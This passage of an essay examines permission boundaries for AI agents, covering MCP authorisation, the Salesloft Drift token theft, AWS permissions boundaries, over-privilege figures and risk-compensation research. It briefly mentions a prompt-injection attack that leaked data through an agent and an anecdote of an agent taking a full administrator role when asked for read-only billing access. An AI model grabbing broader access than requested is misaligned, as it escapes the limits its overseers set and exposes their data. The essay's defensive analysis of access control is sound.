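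A model might be more useful for telling users what a token permits than for replacing scopes, so the service would still enforce the limits. When Yan simulated rules that banned one kind of action, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rules should have covered. It also labelled five of ten difficult tools inconsistently when it classified them repeatedly.

### The cost of reviewing broad access and of leaving it alone

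Google tries to discourage broad requests by reviewing the apps that make them. It classes scopes that give access to most of a user's mail or files as restricted, and a developer who wants one for a public app has to explain why a narrower scope wouldn't be enough. If the app handles the data on its own servers, it also needs a regular security assessment. The process can take weeks and cost money, which is a bigger burden for someone building an agent alone than for a large company. Apps that a company builds for its own staff are exempt, so many workplace agents never go through the review.

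The theft of tokens from Salesloft shows the harm that broad, long-lived access can cause. Many companies had connected Salesloft's Drift, an AI chat tool for sales teams, to their customer records in Salesforce. In August 2025 attackers used stolen Drift tokens to copy records from hundreds of organisations, including several security companies. The records included contact details and the text of support requests, some of which contained passwords and keys for other systems. The attackers didn't need any company's Salesforce password, because each company had already approved Drift's access.

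Salesforce enforced the permissions its customers had set, but those permissions allowed too much. A tool that chats with potential buyers presumably has little need to copy old support requests in bulk. A narrower scope would have helped more than a 90-day limit, because the thefts took only about ten days. The limit would mainly have protected companies that had stopped using Drift and forgotten to disconnect it. The thefts also harmed people whose details were in the records but who had never agreed to the connection.

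Revocation worked better. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's tokens on 20 August, which ended the access for all Drift customers at once. If those customers had given Drift their passwords instead, each would have had to change its own password.

### Authorisation in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A company that wants agents to use its service runs an MCP server, which lists the available tools and carries out the agent's requests. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July 2026 revision, sets out how such servers should use OAuth, though authorisation remains optional.

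The rules recommend least privilege where a server supports it. The server should state which scopes a request needs, and the agent's software should ask for only those. If the server doesn't specify them, the software should request every scope on the server's published list. That list is meant to contain only the scopes that basic use requires, but if a developer puts every scope on it, agents will request them all.

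An agent can also start with little access and request more when a server refuses an action. This is called step-up authorisation in the rules. A calendar agent could start with the free-or-busy scope and request write access only when it needs to book an appointment. This gives developers one less reason to request access before the agent needs it, though each step-up can interrupt the user. To limit interruptions, a server should list all the scopes needed for the current operation together.

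When an agent needs more access, its new request should include the scopes it has already asked for, so that it doesn't lose access it needs for other work. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) connects this clarification with long-running agents, whose needs change as they work. But an agent's access then tends to grow to fit the most demanding task it has ever done. For example, an agent that books one appointment in March may still be able to change the calendar in June.

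Parkinson and colleagues propose that access should also shrink again. The agent would start with a small baseline and could gain more access for a limited time, up to a maximum its owner had set. Each temporary grant would use up part of a budget, with more powerful access using up more. A separate rule would prevent the agent from combining untrusted content, sensitive data and a way to send information out in the same session, the combination that the GitHub attack exploited. The proposal has not yet been tested in practice, and Parkinson and colleagues leave open whether agents would sensibly weigh how much of the budget each request uses.

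Many MCP servers don't use OAuth, so they can't use its scopes to limit access. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) found 7,973 live servers on the internet. Of these, 40.55% required no login, 29.00% used a fixed token or key, and 30.45% used OAuth. Most of the open servers that the researchers sampled looked like tests or demonstrations, so the first figure overstates how much valuable data is exposed. However, one of the sampled servers exposed more than 5,000 internal business records by mistake.

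*Exposed by Design* (2026) reports a worse result, with 380 of 414 audited servers lacking OAuth. The two results differ partly because the researchers chose their servers differently, and servers that outsiders can audit are probably more likely to be open.

Defaults seem to matter a lot. Smithery, a company that hosts MCP servers for developers, puts a login in front of all of them. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) found no open servers there, compared with 35% of servers hosted elsewhere, and attributes the difference to the platform's default rather than to developers' decisions. The 35% appears to represent only seven servers, so it is imprecise. But the explanation is plausible, because a developer on Smithery gets the login without doing anything.

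These studies count the login methods agents use, which reveal little about what agents can do afterwards. A server may use OAuth and still offer a single scope that covers every tool. The third premise depends on how much of their access agents use. Companies already measure this for cloud accounts. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis in which the accounts used only 1% of their permissions.

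## What cloud identity management shows about the cost of narrow permissions

The fourth premise is that a boundary's benefits outweigh the friction it adds. Companies that rent computing from a cloud provider face this trade-off constantly, because every employee and program needs permission for each thing it does there. They can also set permissions much more precisely than someone choosing an OAuth scope. Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023) counts more than 40,000 separate permissions across the main cloud platforms. If these companies still grant broad access, the reason is more likely to be the effort of narrowing it than a lack of suitable permissions.

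### How a cloud provider decides a request

Administrators write policies, which list the actions to allow or deny on particular resources. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, checks each request against every policy that applies to it. AWS (2025) describes the logic of this check, which can be summarized in three rules.

1. AWS denies every request by default, except those from the account's root user, who has full access.
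2. If any policy explicitly denies the action, AWS refuses it, whatever the other policies allow.
3. If no policy denies the action, AWS still refuses it unless a policy explicitly allows it.

An administrator can also attach a second policy that sets the most a user or role may do. (A role is an identity that a program or person takes on for a particular job.) Amazon calls this second policy a "permissions boundary". It is one company's feature, and so only one example of a permission boundary in the general sense. It grants nothing by itself, because the ordinary policy must allow the action too:

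effective permissions = (ordinary policy ∩ boundary) − explicit denials

AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* gives the example of a new employee, Nikhil. His ordinary policy lets him read stored files and gives him full control over user accounts. His boundary allows any use of file storage and three other services, lets him change his own password, and explicitly denies access to the company's logs.

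| Nikhil's request | Ordinary policy | Boundary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a sales file | Allows | Allows | Allowed |
| Delete a sales file | No rule | Allows | Refused |
| Create another user | Allows | No rule | Refused |
| Read the logs | Allows | Denies | Refused |

The difference between "no rule" and "denies" matters because AWS also lets administrators attach policies to resources. If the policy on a stored password names Nikhil as someone who may read it, he can read it even though his boundary has no rule allowing this. A similar policy on the logs would not give him access, because his boundary explicitly denies it. An administrator who wants a limit that resource policies can't override therefore has to write an explicit denial.

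### Letting developers create their own roles

Amazon's permissions boundary is the clearest case of a control that makes delegation more worthwhile. A developer's program needs a role before it can, for example, read files from storage. AWS's *Delegate permission management to developers by using IAM permissions boundaries* warns that someone who can create roles might give one full administrator access, by accident or on purpose. Many companies therefore let only a central team create roles.

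Without a boundary, the process looks like this:

1. The developer asks the central team for a role and waits.
2. The central team, which may serve hundreds of applications, tries to work out what the program needs.
3. The team creates the role, and the developer can run the program.
4. If the program later needs something else, the developer asks again.

With a boundary, it is shorter:

1. The central team writes the boundary once. It lets developers create roles only with the boundary attached, and forbids them to edit or remove it.
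2. The developer creates the role along with the program.
3. AWS enforces the boundary, even if the developer gave the role broader permissions.

AWS's *When and where to use IAM permissions boundaries* describes the central team as a bottleneck that gets worse as a company grows. A permissions boundary removes the wait for that team, which doesn't have to rely on anyone remembering to attach the boundary. In one example, a colleague setting up Nikhil's account forgets to attach it, and AWS blocks the account's creation until the colleague does.

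Permissions may also become narrower when developers write their own roles. According to AWS's *How to let builders create IAM resources while improving security and agility*, overloaded central teams tend to grant too much access to avoid handling every small change. A developer who writes both the role and the program can name the one function the program has to call.

The refund shop's cap lowered risk but added friction. Here the boundary lowers the risk of letting developers create roles and also removes friction, because it replaces a slower control. If a company already let its developers create roles freely, the same boundary would bring only setup work and refused requests. Likewise, a boundary could save someone a lot of time if they now approve each of an agent's actions, but not if they have already given the agent full access.

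Permissions boundaries also have drawbacks. A boundary can be at most 6,144 characters long, and a company with several accounts has to maintain boundaries in each. AWS recommends making them broad enough to suit many programs, so the developer still has to remove plenty of access that a particular program doesn't need. Some mistakes appear only when the program runs. In AWS's tutorial, a developer gives a program a permission outside the boundary. AWS accepts the change, but the program fails when it tries to use the permission.

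When AWS (2018) launched permissions boundaries in July 2018, it said they would help customers "move workloads to AWS faster", but gave no measurement to support the claim. Amazon's guides, Microsoft's permission reports and the studies of GitHub discussed below don't isolate the effect of such controls on cloud adoption. Amazon had been selling cloud computing for twelve years by 2018, so this feature can't explain the growth before then.

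### Proving what a policy can't allow

A large company may have thousands of policies, and testing them with dummy requests covers only the requests that somebody thought to try. Amazon's Zelkova tool instead translates a policy into a logical formula that covers every possible request. The company specifies what should never happen, such as an outsider reading the logs. A solver, a program that searches for ways to satisfy a formula, then either finds a forbidden request that the policy would allow or proves that there is none:

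{requests the policy allows} ∩ {requests that must never succeed} = ∅

Access Analyzer, an AWS service that uses Zelkova, applies this method to find resources that outsiders can reach. Before a policy change takes effect, it can also check whether the new version allows anything the old one did not. A security team could then let a change through without reading it if the software proved that the change added no access.

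Saltzer and Schroeder objected that preventing all unauthorised use means anticipating every threat. Zelkova partly solves this problem, because its proof covers requests that nobody anticipated. But the company still has to name the right things to forbid, and the proof holds only for the policies that the tool examined. A proof about Nikhil's boundary alone would miss the stored password that he can read through another policy. The proof also assumes that Amazon's software enforces policies as the formula describes, and it does not cover what happens to data after a permitted read.

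A proof also does not show that anyone needs the access a policy grants. For example, a policy that allowed everything except reading the logs would pass a check that the logs cannot be read.

### What the 1% and 99.8% figures measure

Besides the 1% figure for cloud accounts, Parkinson and colleagues cite a finding that 99.8% of GitHub workflows had too many permissions. Both figures suggest that people rarely narrow permissions, but neither measures how much access people need.

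The 1% figure comes from Microsoft, which drew on more than 500 risk assessments of organisations' accounts with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It is the share of their permissions that identities (people and programs) used. More than half of these identities were "super admins", with access to everything. An identity with all 40,000 permissions would have to use 400 of them to reach even 1%, so a very low figure is almost inevitable when administrator access is this common. More than 60% of identities had used no permissions for 90 days.

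Much of the excess therefore seems to consist of blanket administrator access and abandoned accounts, which companies could reduce without studying each task in detail. They would still need some care, because an account that looks abandoned may run a yearly job, and removing access could leave a company unable to restore a backup in an emergency.

Microsoft was also selling a product that finds and removes unused permissions. Simons (2023), a Microsoft vice president, offered readers a free risk assessment through it. If the 500 assessments came from such offers, they may overrepresent companies that already suspected a problem. The general pattern is probably real, though, since Microsoft's *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2021) had found that more than 90% of identities used less than 5% of their permissions.

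The 99.8% comes from *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022). A workflow is an automated job, such as testing a program whenever someone changes its code. By default, GitHub let every workflow read and change the code in its repository. Developers could restrict this by adding a few lines to the workflow's file, but only about 900 of 447,238 workflows had those lines. Koishybayev and colleagues counted the rest as over-privileged.

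The figure is thus the share of workflows whose files left the default alone. Some of these workflows needed to change code, especially since the researchers chose repositories where workflows had left visible activity. Even among the 900 workflows that set permissions, only 62% chose read-only. The option was also new, as GitHub (2021) announced it in April 2021, about three months before the end of the period the researchers searched. Owners could also restrict a whole repository or organisation in its settings, and those restrictions would not appear in the workflow files.

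Developers have since narrowed some permissions. Huang and Lin, in *Revisiting Security Practices for GitHub Actions Workflows*, followed 18,938 workflows in popular, active projects. The share that specified no permissions fell from 84.7% in December 2022 to 74.9% in September 2024, but that left about three-quarters of the workflows relying on the default more than three years after the option to set permissions appeared.

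Changing the default may achieve more than waiting for developers to change their files. GitHub (2023) called its old default "too permissive" and made read-only the default for new organisations, while leaving existing ones as they were. Developers in new organisations now have to act to get more access rather than less. A read-only default needn't make automation impractical. GitLab, a competitor, already withheld write access by default, and its users could set up a key for the jobs that needed it.

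### Who pays for a missing permission

When a program lacks a permission it needs, it stops immediately and the developer has to fix it. An excess permission does no harm until an attacker exploits it or someone misuses it by mistake, perhaps years later, and the harm may then fall on somebody other than the developer. Permissions also tend to grow, because administrators add access when people complain about refusals, and almost nobody complains about having too much.

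Suppose that narrowing a role takes a developer two hours, worth $200, and that leaving it broad carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 million breach. The expected loss is $1,000, so the company should pay for the two hours. But the developer is sure to lose the two hours and will almost certainly never see the breach. These numbers are invented, but they show how access can stay broad even when the gain from narrowing it exceeds the friction. The fourth premise could therefore hold for the company but not for the developer who sets the permissions.

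In 2019, an attacker copied personal information about some 106 million people from Capital One, a US bank that kept its data on Amazon's cloud. Many of them had only applied for a credit card. The attacker got in through a security program that was allowed to read the bank's stored files, though it apparently didn't need that permission for its normal work. The extra permission had cost the bank nothing before the attack, but afterward a US regulator fined it $80 million, and it later agreed to pay $190 million to settle a lawsuit by customers.

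Capital One stayed in the cloud after the breach and closed the last of its own data centres in 2020. Even a company that had suffered a large loss evidently thought the benefits were worth the risk.

### Whether agents make narrow permissions cheaper

Companies usually grant access by job rather than by task, because changing an employee's permissions several times a day would take too much time. An agent's task arrives as text, so software could read it and choose the permissions almost instantly. If this worked well, narrow access might add very little work or delay.

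In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (September 2026), Noyan tested the idea on 600 synthetic tasks at a fictional company with six departments. Each task had a label showing which of 15 permissions it needed, such as reading a database or sending external email. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of the tasks, then used the other 100 to compare it with a fixed limit for each department. The comparison measured how much access each removed from an agent that held all 15 permissions, with riskier permissions counting for up to three times as much.

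| Method | Weighted access removed | Tasks that lost a needed permission |
|---|---|---|
| Department limit | 27.9% | 2% |
| Language model | 84.2% | 21% |
| Both | 84.4% | 23% |

The model removed three times as much access as the department limit did, but it wrongly withheld permissions from about ten times as many tasks. Measuring the access removed also favors strict systems, because removing a needed permission counts as an improvement, so a system that refused everything would score 100%. Adding the department limit to the model raised this score by 0.2 points, entirely by removing permissions that two tasks needed.

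Before the experiment, Noyan decided that a version would be fit for practical use only if fewer than 10% of tasks lacked a needed permission and precision, the share of granted permissions that were correct, averaged at least 90%. No version met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, left out a needed permission in only 11% of tasks, but it granted at least one unneeded permission in 42%, compared with 23% for the small model.

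Whether a 23% failure rate is too high depends on what each failure costs. The cap in the refund shop cut the expected loss by $4 per action. A control with the same benefit that wrongly refused 23% of actions would still increase delegation if each refusal cost less than about $17. A refusal probably costs much less than that if someone is available to add the missing permission. One that stops a job overnight could easily cost more, so narrow permissions may suit supervised agents better than unattended ones.

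Noyan also tried rules against dangerous combinations of permissions, such as reading an uploaded file and making web requests, which together would let an agent leak the file. These rules added nothing when the model was working. With the model switched off, they reduced three departments' access by 11.5% to 13.6% but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 didn't need both permissions in the combination and were blocked because the department held both. Checking each step the agent takes should avoid most of these refusals, but Noyan has not tested this.

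All the tasks were legitimate, so the experiment doesn't show how the system would handle an attack. An attacker who could alter the task description might get the model to grant more access. Some permissions were also too coarse for any model to choose well. For example, the "read the database" permission covered both harmless and highly sensitive records, and it accounted for a quarter of the small model's unnecessary grants.

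Agents may also prefer broad access when they can choose it. Someone at Anthropic asked an agent for read-only billing access, and the agent chose a full administrator role. That role would include the billing data, so choosing it avoids the work of finding the right narrow permission, as it does for a hurried developer. A boundary like Nikhil's would have limited what any role the agent chose could do.

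The access budget that Parkinson and colleagues proposed in October 2026 is meant to discourage such choices by showing agents the cost of access while they plan. Each kind of access has a weight, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for changing settings or permissions. The agent spends its budget at a rate of

cost per minute = (sum of weights) / (1 − φ)

where φ is the share of a forbidden combination already present in the session. With one of three dangerous elements present, access costs 1.5 times its weight, and with two it costs three times. The system refuses the third at any price.

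In a worked example, an agent has to fix a fault that stops source code from being built into a working program. Permission to read the code costs 1.5 units a minute, and permission to read and write it costs 12. The agent reads for six minutes to find the fault, obtains write access for another six to fix it, and then gives up both permissions. This costs 93 units, including a small surcharge for repeated requests. Holding both permissions for 20 minutes from the start would have cost 240.

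These numbers are only illustrative, and a real agent might ignore the costs or save its budget by leaving the task unfinished. Parkinson and colleagues also did not measure wrongful refusals, although some seem certain to occur. For example, the rule against dangerous combinations would stop an agent from moving private code to a public repository even when the owner wanted it to, unless the owner approved an exception.

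They suggest comparing agents given no cost information, agents told to prefer narrow access, agents shown the costs, and agents shown the costs and held to an enforced budget. If showing the costs were enough to make agents choose narrower access, companies could reduce needless access without adding refusals.

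## Whether a feeling of control leads people to take more risk

A boundary can be well worth its friction to the people who use it and still increase total harm if they respond by delegating much more. The fifth premise is that they don't respond this strongly. Economists call it risk compensation when people take more risk because something protects them, which offsets part or all of the protection. They have argued about it for decades in the case of cars, and psychologists have looked for something similar in how people share personal information.

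### Car safety rules

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government made several safety features compulsory in new cars, including seat belts for all occupants, a padded instrument panel and a steering column that absorbs energy in a crash, according to Econlib. Engineering studies implied that annual highway deaths would have been 20% higher without such devices. But the economist Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that the rules had not reduced deaths.

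Peltzman estimated how many people would have died without the rules and compared this with the number who actually died. In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman thinks you should belt* (2016), he recalled that his research assistant "couldn't find any benefit". The data suggested that the rules had saved some car occupants but led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents. Peltzman thought drivers drove more recklessly because they were less likely to be hurt in a crash. He attributed part of the missing benefit to the fact that buyers would have wanted some safety equipment even without the rules.

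The rules would have increased total deaths only if drivers' extra risk-taking had offset more than the whole safety benefit, and even Peltzman claimed only that the offset was "virtually complete". But a full offset can still be unjust. If ten fewer occupants die and ten more pedestrians do, the total is unchanged, but the rules have moved the risk onto people who get no protection from a seat belt. The refund shop's customers were in the same position, because the owner's cap did nothing to protect their details.

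Other researchers soon challenged the result. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reconstructed his equations for deaths over time and found that they were unstable, included some arbitrarily chosen variables and left out important factors. *A Critical Analysis of Peltzman's "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) noted that several researchers had found large reductions in occupants' deaths in crashes. That evidence can't settle the dispute, because more reckless driving would show up as more crashes and more deaths outside the car.

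Later estimates mostly found that riskier driving offset only part of the safety gain, or none of it. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and Offsetting Behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but the direct effects of the safety devices appeared to "swamp" it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note on Peltzman's Theory of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's own model with richer data and found little or no offset. Cohen and Einav (2003) studied laws requiring seat belt use and found no evidence of an offset, according to the blog post *Peltzman Effect*. A literature review by the Belgian research centre Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006) concluded that road users "sometimes" offset safety measures, and that studies had shown this for several measures, in both individual driving and accident figures. Peltzman's own second publication from 1975, *Regulation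 of Automobile Safety*, made a more modest claim, finding the evidence "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

These studies all have to separate the effect of a safety measure from the effect of the kind of driver who has it. Grabiszewski and Horenstein (2023), in *Unraveling the Peltzman Effect*, used data from iRacing, an online racing simulator, and found that the apparent backfiring of safety measures disappeared once they accounted for drivers' skill. Someone could make the same mistake with agents by comparing a careless team that has strong boundaries with a careful team that has none, and blaming the boundaries for the difference.

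The bias can also go in the opposite direction. af Wåhlberg and Dorn (2024), in *Meta-analysis of the Safety Effect of Electronic Stability Control*, warn that studies of this anti-skid system may have exaggerated its benefits. Drivers who chose to buy it may have differed from other drivers, and people may adapt to it over a longer period than most studies cover. A three-month trial of an agent could miss the same kind of gradual adaptation.

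Overall, the car evidence favours the fifth premise, since a partial offset still leaves people safer than before. But it may not carry over to agents. A driver who feels safer can go a little faster, but is unlikely to drive twice as far, because driving takes time. The shop owner went from 400 actions to 700 without doing any more work. Total harm depends on how much more people delegate when risk falls. Drivers also have a strong reason to stay careful, since they would be in any crash themselves.

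How much people adapt probably also depends on how often they notice the protection. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), a book chapter, quotes an early argument that better brakes alone would not make driving safer, because drivers would soon learn the new stopping distance and leave the same relative margin as before. Drivers feel the brakes at every junction but notice the steering column's protection only in a crash, so I would expect brakes to change driving more. Similarly, an owner will keep noticing a refund cap that regularly blocks payments.

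### Three experiments on sharing personal information

Safety features in cars do protect people, though drivers may offset some of that protection by taking more risk. A feeling of control might also lead people to take more risk when they are no safer, or even less safe. Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein (2013) call this the "control paradox" in *Misplaced Confidences* and tested it in three experiments with 466 students in total.

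In the first, 132 students filled in a survey for a new campus networking site, which the researchers said would launch at the end of the term. Students could skip any of the 40 questions, some of which were intrusive. The researchers told one group that the site would publish everyone's profile, and the other that it would publish only half the profiles, chosen at random. The random choice took away some of the students' control over whether their answers appeared, but it also halved the risk that anyone would see them.

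Students answered 80.8% of the intrusive questions when publication was certain and 61.5% when it was left to chance. The site would therefore have published answers to about 81% of the intrusive questions in the first group and about 31% in the second. Chance alone would have reduced the share to about 40%, and the students' own caution reduced it further to about 31%.

Students may also have answered fewer questions because a profile that might never appear is less worth filling in. Brandimarte and colleagues checked this by counting the words students wrote when answering open-ended questions about their courses, and found no significant difference between the groups. The gap in response rates was also larger for intrusive questions, so lower effort probably wasn't the only cause. But students may have disclosed less because a site that picks profiles by lottery seemed strange or badly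 run. Neither group had a setting for controlling publication, so the experiment tested certainty at least as directly as it tested control.

The second experiment, with 200 students, kept the two publication rules and varied the audience. Some were told that only other students could see the site, and some were told that faculty could see it too. Students answered clearly fewer intrusive questions if faculty could see the site when publication was uncertain, but the larger audience made much less difference when publication was certain. Students also reported more concern about privacy when there was a 50% chance that other students would see their profile than when students and faculty were certain to have access to it.

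The third experiment gave people more control instead of less. The 134 participants answered ten yes-or-no questions about acts such as stealing, lying and taking drugs, and the researchers said they planned to publish the anonymous answers in a research bulletin.

| Group | How participants gave permission to publish |
|---|---|
| Implicit control | By answering a question |
| Overall control | By ticking one box that covered all their answers |
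| Control by question | By ticking a separate box for each answer |
| Overall control with personal details | By ticking one box for the answers, and others for gender, age and country of birth |

In the three groups with boxes, the researchers would publish nothing unless the participant ticked a box. Everyone who saw a single overall box ticked it. Everyone in the fourth group also agreed to publish all three personal details, which makes a person much easier to identify. The share of answers that participants both gave and agreed to publish was about 25 percentage points higher with one overall box than in the implicit group, and 36 points higher with a box for each question. But participants in the implicit group could also have kept any answer from being published by leaving the question blank.

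Brandimarte and colleagues explain these results by distinguishing the release of information from its use. People can decide whether to release a fact about themselves, but the harm depends on who sees it and what they do with it. A box that asks about release focuses people on the decision they control, so they pay less attention to how the information might be used. People also tend to overrate the importance of their own actions compared with other people's, and often don't think about what will happen once the information is out.

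If this is right, a detailed permission menu could have a similar effect. An agent might ask its user to approve each folder it opens, and the user might feel in control after twenty such decisions. But these decisions don't limit what the agent does with the contents. It could still quote a medical letter in an email to a colleague. Feeling in control, the user might connect more folders than if the agent had asked for nothing.

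### How far to trust the experiments

All the participants were students, and the researchers measured risk-taking by whether people answered survey questions. Admitting to a lie in an anonymous survey carries little risk, so it may be a poor guide to the risks people would take with a bank account.

As Brandimarte and colleagues acknowledge, there was also no right amount of disclosure to compare the answers with. They argue instead that people responded to something that shouldn't matter, such as a tick box, and ignored something that should, such as how easily others could identify them. This suggests that people misjudged the risk, but it doesn't show whether they overestimated or underestimated it. In the first experiment, the students who faced the lottery may have been the ones who misjudged it, by holding back when they had less to fear. The equivalent for agents would be people who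 delegate too little because they can't see the boundary that protects them.

Two of the reported p-values don't match their test statistics, and one of them matters for the second experiment. The reported p-value for the effect of adding faculty to the audience when publication was certain is 0.052, just above the usual threshold for significance, but the test statistic implies about 0.39. If the statistic is correct, the larger audience had no detectable effect on those students, which would fit the theory better than the published p-value does. The error is still some reason to repeat the experiment.

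Nobody appears to have published a direct replication, and related research is mixed. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants to test the widely held view that merely having a choice gives people an illusion of control. Choice rarely made people feel more likely to get a good outcome unless it actually improved their chances. This counts against the idea that any extra switch will make people overconfident. It doesn't refute the control paradox, because the tick boxes gave people real control over publication, and their supposed mistake was to overlook everything else.

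Masur and Ranzini repeated three influential studies of how people share information on social networks. About two-thirds of the original effects were statistically significant and in the same direction, but the well-known finding that people who worry more about privacy share less was reversed. This casts some doubt on Brandimarte and colleagues' explanation of the third experiment, in which they argue that explicit control led to more disclosure partly by reducing people's worries. FORRT's database of replications also lists poor results for two other privacy findings. Its entry *Defaults, Framing and Privacy* lists one failed and one mixed attempt to repeat a classic result on how default settings affect consent, and *Hiding Personal Information Reveals the Worst* lists a failed attempt to repeat a study of how people judge those who withhold information.

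The control paradox is therefore a plausible risk for agents but not an established pattern, and the exact percentages shouldn't be relied on for other settings.

### Facebook's simpler privacy settings

Evidence from real behaviour comes from a charity that advertised on Facebook in 2010 to raise support for girls' education in East Africa. The charity aimed its adverts at graduates of certain colleges and fans of certain celebrities, and randomly varied whether the text named the college or celebrity or made a general appeal.

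Partway through, after months of criticism, Facebook changed its privacy settings. Users had faced 50 settings with more than 170 options. The change gave them one simple control, let them hide their list of friends and let them stop, with a single click, outside apps from reading their personal information. Facebook did not change how advertisers used data to target or personalise adverts.

Tucker (2014), in *Social Networks, Personalized Advertising, and Privacy Controls*, found that people were nearly twice as likely to click on personalised adverts after the change, but no more likely to click on general adverts aimed at the same groups. In the working paper, Tucker (2010) estimates the increase at about 2.4 clicks per 10,000 views, from a base of 2.3. The adverts reached 1.2 million people but drew only 1,995 clicks in all, which is a fairly small number from which to estimate a doubling.

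The charity randomised its advert text, but Facebook did not randomise the timing of its change, so something else could have made people friendlier to personalised adverts that week. Tucker found similar results in a ten-day period around the change, and no such jump in an earlier ten-day period without a change. The general adverts are also a good comparison, because anything that increased clicks on all adverts should have affected them too. But the change followed weeks of hostile press coverage, which had probably made people unusually wary of adverts that seemed to use their personal information. Some of the increase may have come from that coverage dying down.

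The result fits two accounts of what control does. The first is that people use a service more when they trust it. The new settings had given people protection from outside apps and from strangers who looked at their profiles, so they had less to fear from Facebook as a whole and could reasonably respond to an advert that interested them. The second is that the settings reassured people without protecting them. The charity's adverts drew on the same data as before, so if that had been a reason not to click in early May, it was still a reason in June.

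The increase was larger for adverts that mentioned something unusual about a person, and it roughly disappeared for audiences of more than about 372,000 people. This suggests that people had worried about adverts that seemed to track them personally, but it doesn't show whether they were right to stop worrying. The increase was also larger in groups that were more likely to use opt-out privacy settings. People in these groups may have clicked more because they had protected themselves, or because they had worried most and the announcement reassured them. Data on who had changed their settings would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but Tucker had none.

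A company that sells agents could see the same pattern after adding a permissions page. Customers might connect more accounts because they have used the page to remove access they didn't want the agent to have, or only because they have seen that the page exists, and the sales figures would look the same in both cases.

### Automation and reliable warnings

Handing a task to a machine can also make people feel less in control. In *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, Chen and Zhang (2025) studied this with a standard laboratory game in which each pump of a simulated balloon earns a little money, but the player loses that balloon's earnings if it bursts. In the first of three experiments, 55 students either pumped the balloon themselves or started the pumping and let a computer continue until they told it to stop. They took less risk with the computer, averaging 14.8 pumps on balloons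 that didn't burst, versus 17.0 by hand.

The second experiment varied how much of the starting action the computer decided, such as when to begin and which key to press. As the computer decided more, students' average rating of their control fell from 5.1 to 3.8 on a seven-point scale. They also tended to stop earlier, but only by about one pump.

In the third, the computer could give a warning when the balloon was about half full. Students knew before each balloon whether the chance of a warning was 20%, 50% or 80%. When warnings were more reliable, students felt more in control and pumped more, with the average rising from 32.5 pumps to 37.4. The number of burst balloons did not change significantly.

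The extra risk-taking in this last experiment looks justified. A player warned at the halfway point knows roughly how much further the balloon can go, so more warnings let players earn more without bursting more balloons. People did more with a better safeguard and apparently lost nothing by it, which is what advocates of boundaries hope for. However, the students always knew the true reliability, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have done if told that a 20% reliable system was 80% reliable. They also learned within seconds whether they had gone too far, while someone who gives an agent too much access may not find out for months.

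The first two experiments suggest that automation alone doesn't make people reckless and may make them more cautious. A visible boundary might remove that caution by restoring the feeling of control. Whether that is good depends on how well the boundary works. The samples were small, though, and each pump in the game was worth only a fraction of a cent, so the results may not apply to a company's payment system.

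### Actual protection and visible protection

Telling justified from unjustified delegation requires knowing whether people respond to the protection they actually have or only to the protection they can see. In the refund shop, the weak cap led the owner to add 300 actions, but its actual protection justified only 100 of them. In most of the evidence from outside AI, actual and visible protection changed together. To separate their effects, a researcher would need to change each while holding the other constant, for example by tightening a spending limit without changing what the user sees, and by adding a reassuring dashboard without changing the limit.

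Adjerid, Peer and Acquisti (2018), in *Beyond the Privacy Paradox*, ran experiments that come close to this test. As they explain in *The Paradox of Wanting Privacy but Behaving as If It Didn't Matter* (2018), participants took two surveys in a row. In the first, some had strong protection for their answers, with encryption and no link to their email address, and others had weak protection. In the second, everyone had the same medium level of protection, which felt like an improvement to people who had started with weak protection and a loss to those who had started with strong protection.

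Both the actual level of protection and the sense that it had changed could influence how much people disclosed. But when people predicted what they would do, they overestimated the effect of actual protection and underestimated the effect of the perceived change. Adjerid and colleagues had told them accurately how their data would be protected, so ignorance of the protections doesn't explain this. The result suggests that verification may not be enough to prevent over-delegation. A company that moves from an agent with no limits to one with a weak cap might relax because the limits have improved, even if it has read an accurate report on how weak the cap is.

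The finding about feelings is in doubt, because Hermes, Hillebrand and colleagues repeated the study in Germany and got a different result (*Objective versus Relative Risk in Privacy Decision Making*, 2020). Actual protection and the feeling of a change affected only what people said they would do, not what they disclosed. Hermes and colleagues suggest that their German students cared more about privacy than the original American participants and were unwilling to reveal much under any conditions. That is possible, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result.

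The original study and the German replication do agree that actual protection affects people's stated intentions more than their behaviour. This weakens survey evidence for boundaries, such as the finding that far fewer people would refuse Zoom's request for calendar data if it were narrower. People may sincerely expect to give a safer product more access, but decide on some other basis when the request appears.

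## How people delegate to AI agents under different permission designs

People's statements about what they would delegate to an agent are a weak guide to what they will delegate. Usage records and experiments in which people answer an agent's requests are better evidence. Most of this evidence concerns approval prompts, automated review and standing rules, which a person sets in advance to define what the agent may always or never do. A good design would increase the work people delegate, stop harmful actions and let legitimate work through. These aims can conflict, since blocking every action would prevent harm but also stop legitimate work, so a result for one aim means little without results for the others.

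### How delegation changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models, many of them in Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, but users could turn on full auto-approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.

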